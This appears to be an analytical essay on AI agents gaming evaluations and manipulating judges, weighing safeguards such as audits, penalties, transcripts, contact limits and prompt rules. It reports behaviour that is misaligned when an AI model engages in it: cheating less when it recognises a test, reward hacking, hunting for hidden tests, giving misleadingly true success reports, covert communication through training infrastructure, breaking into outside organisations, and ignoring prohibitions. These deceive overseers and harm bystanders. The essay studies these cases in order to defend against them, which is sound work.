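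A low failure rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut, and it did so in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice began the prompt by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. In some attempts, Fable 5.2 also lied about the numbers in its code so plausibly that peralice at first thought the grader had made a mistake.

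These results come from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. But even without the extra sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement may be real. If the rest of the improvement depends on the model recognising tests, a referee or maintainer would see more cheating than Gray Swan did.

Cheating rates also have to fall faster than use grows for the number of incidents to fall. If a developer cut its model's cheating rate from 10% to 1% while the number of tasks rose twentyfold, the number of incidents would double. Most would probably be minor, as they are in the public complaints, but the rare serious ones could become more frequent too. Gray Swan's published descriptions don't include any scenario that measures how often an agent manipulates a human judge.

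### What would distinguish the two views

Christiano's scenarios and the milder view make similar predictions about the present. In both, agents cheat clumsily, people notice and the measures improve. We therefore can't determine which view is right from the incidents of 2026 or from a year of falling cheating rates.

The predictions differ about what happens as agents get better. If institutions are keeping up, people should find gamed verdicts sooner, and surprise inspections should find no more cheating than announced tests. If Christiano is right, people would report fewer problems but take longer to discover each one, and investigators would rely more and more on AI systems whose work they couldn't check. Institutions could look for this difference by reopening a random sample of old verdicts each year and recording how many were wrong and how long the errors had gone unnoticed.

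## Safeguards for the judge and for the agent

Institutions can change how they judge work, and developers and operators can change the agents that produce it. Every safeguard has drawbacks, and most block only some kinds of manipulation. Economists have long studied a similar problem that arises when employers can measure only part of their employees' work.

### Rewarding only what someone measures

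*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker has limited attention, so paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if the employer can measure part of the work well.

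Suppose a worker chooses efforts t, which cost the worker C(t) and bring the employer a benefit B(t). The employer sees only the signals x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random noise, and pays a wage of αᵀx + β. The worker then chooses the efforts that maximise

αᵀμ(t) − C(t).

The employer's benefit, B, does not appear in this expression, so the worker serves the employer only as far as the signals track that benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that unwanted activities, such as manipulating the accounts, can also move the signals.

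A prize is the opposite of a fixed wage, because the whole reward depends on one verdict. A funder could get closer to a fixed wage by drawing winners at random from all proposals that meet a basic standard. Applicants would then gain nothing by polishing a proposal beyond that standard, but outstanding proposals would often lose. In the model, it is also better to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, an operator could have an agent write a formal proof, which a program can check, and have a person describe the result and credit earlier work.

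*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this theory to AI and proves that agents will neglect whatever their evaluators don't measure. The proof needs four assumptions:

- the quality of the work has more than one dimension;
- the evaluator measures only some of them;
- the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation;
- the agent's resources are limited.

Let w_i be the true importance of quality i, and r_i the weight that the evaluator gives it. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to what its principal really wants. The agent then acts as if quality i had the weight

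- λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluator measures it
- (1 − λ)·w_i if not.

In an invented example, a paper's clarity and soundness matter equally, but the reviewer can measure only clarity. All the w and r are 1, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting the effort equally would produce the best paper. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on clarity, and total quality is about 5% lower than the best paper's. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on clarity, and total quality is 23% lower. The theorem guarantees some distortion in both cases, but a judge could easily accept the 5% loss.

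The result doesn't apply if the evaluator measures everything that matters. A proof checker nearly does this for correctness, but not for importance or credit. The result's proof also assumes that the evaluator measures some qualities and misses the others entirely. The paper argues that a single overall score is even worse, because it gives the agent only one number to work with. That seems wrong, since a score that gave every quality its true weight, though hard to produce, would leave the agent no reason to neglect any of them.

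A fifth assumption is that each tool an agent uses adds at least one quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent can combine them badly. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. An evaluator who can check three qualities per tool would cover at most 55% of them with 10 tools and 29% with 20.

All of this concerns neglect and assumes that the evaluator is fixed. The paper only conjectures that agents above some level of ability would also try to make their work harder to evaluate, which is closer to manipulating a referee.

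### What a judge can change

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes in their tasks, state clear rules and agree on which tools and sources an agent may use. They were writing about benchmarks. A journal or prize committee has to protect people as well as programs, and it has more options:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
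| Independent replication | Invented data and selective reporting | Time and computing, sometimes as much as the original work | The second team reuses the agent's faulty code |
| Blinded review | Borrowed prestige, if the judge doesn't know the author; flattery and threats, if the author doesn't know the judge | Judges can't consider an author's record | In a small field, people guess the names |
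| Checks the agent can't see | Work tailored to the test | Outsiders can't tell whether the test is fair | The agent finds the checks or learns them over many attempts |
| Verified identity | Invented supporters, and banned applicants who return under new names | Privacy, and the loss of anonymous contributors | The operator recruits real people to vouch for the work |
| No private contact with judges | Private lobbying, bribes and threats | Honest questions take longer | The agent applies pressure in public |
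| Disclosed transcripts | False accounts of how the agent did the work | Reading time and trade secrets | The operator withholds some runs |
| Submission limits | Swamping and repeated attempts | Productive honest contributors have to wait | One operator uses many accounts |
| Delayed or revocable awards | Flaws that take years to surface | Honest winners wait for their reward or can't rely on it | Others have already built on the work |

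Some of these safeguards depend on others. If each of an agent's submissions has a 5% chance of wrongful acceptance, the agent has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, but less than 10% in two. A limit of two submissions per account would therefore help a lot, unless the operator can open ten accounts and make 20 attempts anyway. Verifying identity prevents this, but seems to conflict with blinded review. An editor can resolve the conflict by checking the names and hiding them from the referees, much as First Proof replaced the names of AI systems with those of animals.

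A ban on private contact also spares the judge from having to decide whether a friendly message was honest persuasion or flattery, because she can report any private message regardless of its content. The ban would not have stopped the public attack on matplotlib's maintainer.

Hidden checks protect a score better than they change an agent's behaviour. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding agents hard problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to get them. The agents searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw files behind that history, and finally the whole file system for newer code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. A judge who hides her checks should also record attempts to find them, since even a failed attempt is evidence about the agent. Secrecy can also shift the harm to bystanders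 such as Hugging Face, even if the judge draws her tests at random, as Truong and colleagues suggest.

Transcripts matter because an agent's own account of its work is often incomplete. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models worked on coding tasks with a test that contradicted the specification. Three of the models cheated in 264 episodes but clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%). One changed its program to satisfy the faulty test and then reported that "all five tests pass". The claim was literally true, so a judge who checked it would have found no error.

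Reading the full record takes much more work. Kouremetis had to check 1,518 transcripts for cheating, averaging about 111 messages each. An LLM judge often missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages. The team had to add a program that searched for suspicious patterns, a second look by the LLM judge, and a human reviewer for the remaining disagreements. A transcript also covers only one run. An operator who ran an experiment 20 times could disclose only the one that worked, so a journal would need applicants to register each run before it starts, or get the logs from the company that hosts the agent.

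### How much checking is enough

Suppose a prize is worth 1 to an agent. Honest work wins it 10% of the time, and manipulation wins it 40% of the time if nobody notices. The judge detects manipulation with probability q, in which case the agent gets no prize and suffers a further loss L. Manipulation is then worth

0.4(1 − q) − qL

on average, and honest work is worth 0.1. The agent does better to work honestly if

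q > 0.3 / (0.4 + L).

| Further loss if caught (L) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 10 | 3% |

An agent that is indifferent to penalties loses only the prize when caught, so the judge would have to catch it more than 75% of the time. If the agent's loss from being caught equals the value of the prize, about 21% is enough. Difficult problems require more checking. If honest work succeeded only 1% of the time, the required detection rate would rise from 75% to 97.5% for the indifferent agent and from 21% to 28% for the other.

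The detection rate is the share of submissions that the judge audits, multiplied by the chance that an audit finds the manipulation. If that chance is 60%, even auditing every submission wouldn't deter an agent with L = 0, but auditing a random 36% of submissions would deter an agent with L = 1. A conference that replicated one paper in ten and caught nine in ten of the fakes among them would have a detection rate of 9%, which would deter only authors who stand to lose about three times what acceptance is worth.

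Taking back an award removes the prize but adds no penalty, so L stays at zero. But it gives people more time to find the manipulation. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, they have a 76% chance of finding it within four years, which is just enough. A waiting period like the Clay Mathematics Institute's has the same effect, and the institute doesn't have to recover any money.

Heavier penalties increase the harm from false accusations, so they are a poor substitute for careful checking. With L = 1, an honest agent that faces a 10% risk of wrongful conviction has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.01, so it should not enter. With L = 10, a 1% risk is enough to drive it away. The best LLM detector in the BadScientist experiment wrongly flagged 45% of the real papers, so no committee should impose a serious penalty based on that detector's output alone.

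### Whether a penalty reaches the agent

These figures assume that the agent weighs the consequences and cares about them. A small experiment suggests that a threat can sometimes work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project with OpenAI's o3 on a task where the model was supposed to speed up a training script but could copy the finished weights instead. The model cheated in all ten runs. Explaining that copying was not allowed made no difference. Adding "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced the cheating to three runs in ten.

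The drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, though a little-tested LLM judge decided what counted as cheating. Disqualification carries no penalty beyond the lost score (L = 0), so the threat may have worked by making o3 think that cheating would fail, rather than by making it fear punishment. o3 went back to cheating when the same task looked like a casual request from a colleague, with no mention of disqualification.

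A threat that nobody enforces may soon lose its effect, as it did for the DeepMind agent that decided its instructions were bluffing.

Redwood Research argues that many fitness-seekers would be too short-sighted to care about being caught later, at least until developers train them to care. If so, revoking an award after four years would not deter such an agent. An AI that wanted to stay in use might care, but it would also have a reason to hide its misconduct, and perhaps that of other copies of itself.

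Penalties are more likely to work on an operator, which can lose money, access and its reputation. That gives it a reason to supervise its agent and choose an honest model. But a model that cheats without getting caught would serve the operator just as well, and the operator may be unable to tell which kind it has. Penalties also can't reach operators who stay anonymous, as the person who ran the matplotlib agent has. An institution could ask for a deposit and keep it if it detects manipulation. A deposit of half the prize would lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 75% to 33%, but it would also keep out honest applicants who couldn't afford it.

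### Better training signals

If penalties don't reach an agent reliably, its developer can try to train it not to cheat. The obvious method is to have another model monitor training and lower the score whenever it finds cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and might teach a model to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the loophole and then fix the scoring so that the trick no longer raises the score.

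*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. An agent with these habits might write its papers for an imagined referee and bury a real problem among trivial caveats.

Fixing one flaw doesn't always stop agents from finding another. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, first to exchange messages and later to gain control of it. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. The attack on Hugging Face came soon afterwards. Besides fixing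 such a flaw, a developer may need to discard the training done while it was open, which is expensive.

Redwood Research also suggests spending more on accurate scoring near the end of training, especially for work that is hard to check, such as safety research. Its other suggestion is that developers use a trusted part of the prompt to describe honestly what they reward. A model that has learned to trust such descriptions could adapt to a better standard with little or no new training. A fitness-seeker would then aim for something closer to what people want, though this wouldn't make it honest. The method would stop working if the model found out that its developer had lied.

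Inoculation prompting permits the cheating during training and is meant to prevent the worse behaviour that can follow from it, not the cheating itself. Referees aren't part of training, so none of these methods lets a developer directly control how a model treats them. The methods help only as far as habits learned in training carry over to the model's dealings with referees.

### Limits on contacting other people

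An operator can also restrict whom an agent may contact. It could block email and new accounts, allow only certain websites, or approve each message to a stranger. This would stop an agent from inventing supporters or threatening a critic, whatever its motives. But the agent also couldn't report a bug or ask a mathematician about an unclear step on its own.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason to accept this drawback sometimes. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it, and restrictions are most useful when the task is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to focus on the job. By the same logic, an agent that writes grant proposals needs tighter limits than one that writes a program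 that has to pass a thorough test.

An explicit prohibition may not stop an agent. In the AI Security Institute's replays of the July attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 cases even after the researchers had added one. Blocking the connection doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but agents may misuse a channel they need for their work, as OpenAI's models did with the internal software system. Having the operator approve each message fails if the operator pays as little attention as the matplotlib agent's operator did. No restriction can cover the submission itself, which has to reach the judge and may contain hidden instructions.

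### Telling an agent not to cheat

The easiest safeguard is to add a sentence to the prompt, but in 2025 this seemed almost useless. METR took one task that o3 often cheated on, the same training script as in the later replication, and ran each of five prompts 20 times. It counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. With every prompt, the rate was between 70% and 95%, even when METR told o3 that its script would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease. With 20 runs per prompt, a difference of 10 points is only two runs. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time.

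Newer models respond much better to being told not to cheat. Phan and colleagues gave agents difficult tasks in ten categories and planted a way to cheat in most of them. The overall score averages nine categories that count attempts to cheat and a tenth that measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards its user's views. They then added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts.

| Model | Cheating score without the reminder | With "Don't cheat!" |
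|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

The wording of the prompt affects how agents behave. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher when told to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. In a chess task, agents cheated much less when asked to demonstrate their ability against other players than when asked to beat the best chess programs. An operator who wants a theorem should therefore ask the agent to prove one rather than to win a prize.

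The standard prompts in CheatBench imply that the work should be honest but mostly don't list what is forbidden. Phan and colleagues argue that people rarely list every forbidden shortcut in ordinary work, and that an agent can infer from a ban that somebody may be checking. Part of the improvement could come from that hint. But agents that said they suspected the test was about their honesty did not cheat less often.

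One category resembles the running example. Agents had to prove an open conjecture on their own, and a background page linked to an archive with a claimed proof, which they would be cheating to open. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of cheating of the nine agents, 11.2%, but it opened the archive in 62% of its attempts. Across the nine agents, the rate for this category ranged from 52% to 98%. A low average can therefore hide a high rate on the kind of task that a prize committee would care about. The software that runs the agent also matters. When the researchers moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's own software to a general-purpose program, its average rate of cheating rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

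Agents respond similarly to instructions in hacking tasks. Kouremetis compared three prompts. The first didn't mention cheating, the second forbade it, and the third listed forbidden acts, said someone was monitoring the run and threatened automatic failure.

| Prompt | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Plain rule | 18.6% | 36.0% |
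| List, monitoring and threat | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The rules didn't reduce honest results, and may have pushed some models to try harder. The last prompt changed several things at once, so the effect of the threat alone is unclear. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the results for individual models are unreliable. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt. Models searched for published solutions far less often, but seven that had never looked for answers in the test's own files began to do so.

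*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern in all five models it tested. Cheating fell as the rules got stricter but never reached zero, while extra pressure to win made little difference. A plain instruction is worth including, especially for an agent that would otherwise assume a shortcut is acceptable, but it protects a judge less well on very hard tasks. These experiments used planted files, published answers and automatic graders, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would treat a referee.

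### Who answers for an agent's conduct

An agent can't pay a fine, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it does. The developer trained it, and the operator chose its task, instructions and permissions. They may be different parties, and each can blame the other. The operator of the matplotlib agent denied ordering the attack. In the July attack, the operator was a government institute that had turned off the developer's filters.

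An institution such as a journal could use its own rules to make a named person responsible for everything an agent did to get a paper accepted, even if that person didn't know about it. The editor would then not have to prove intent. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a related conclusion from their model of companies, that one person should be responsible for each task. The journal's rule would be hard on a careful researcher whose agent misbehaved because of a fault in its training. It would be fairer if she could recover her losses from the developer, provided she had followed its instructions. A journal can't arrange that, and its rules would do little to deter an operator who doesn't mind being banned.

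Public authorities can impose larger penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must look for dangers in those models and limit those dangers. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 3% of its yearly sales. The first test of these powers comes from the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By late August, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

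In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Commission's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

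The Commission has not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

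OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own models in these tests, so each was both developer and operator. A fine would help establish what developers owe outsiders during testing, but not who is liable when a customer's agent deceives a journal or a prize committee.
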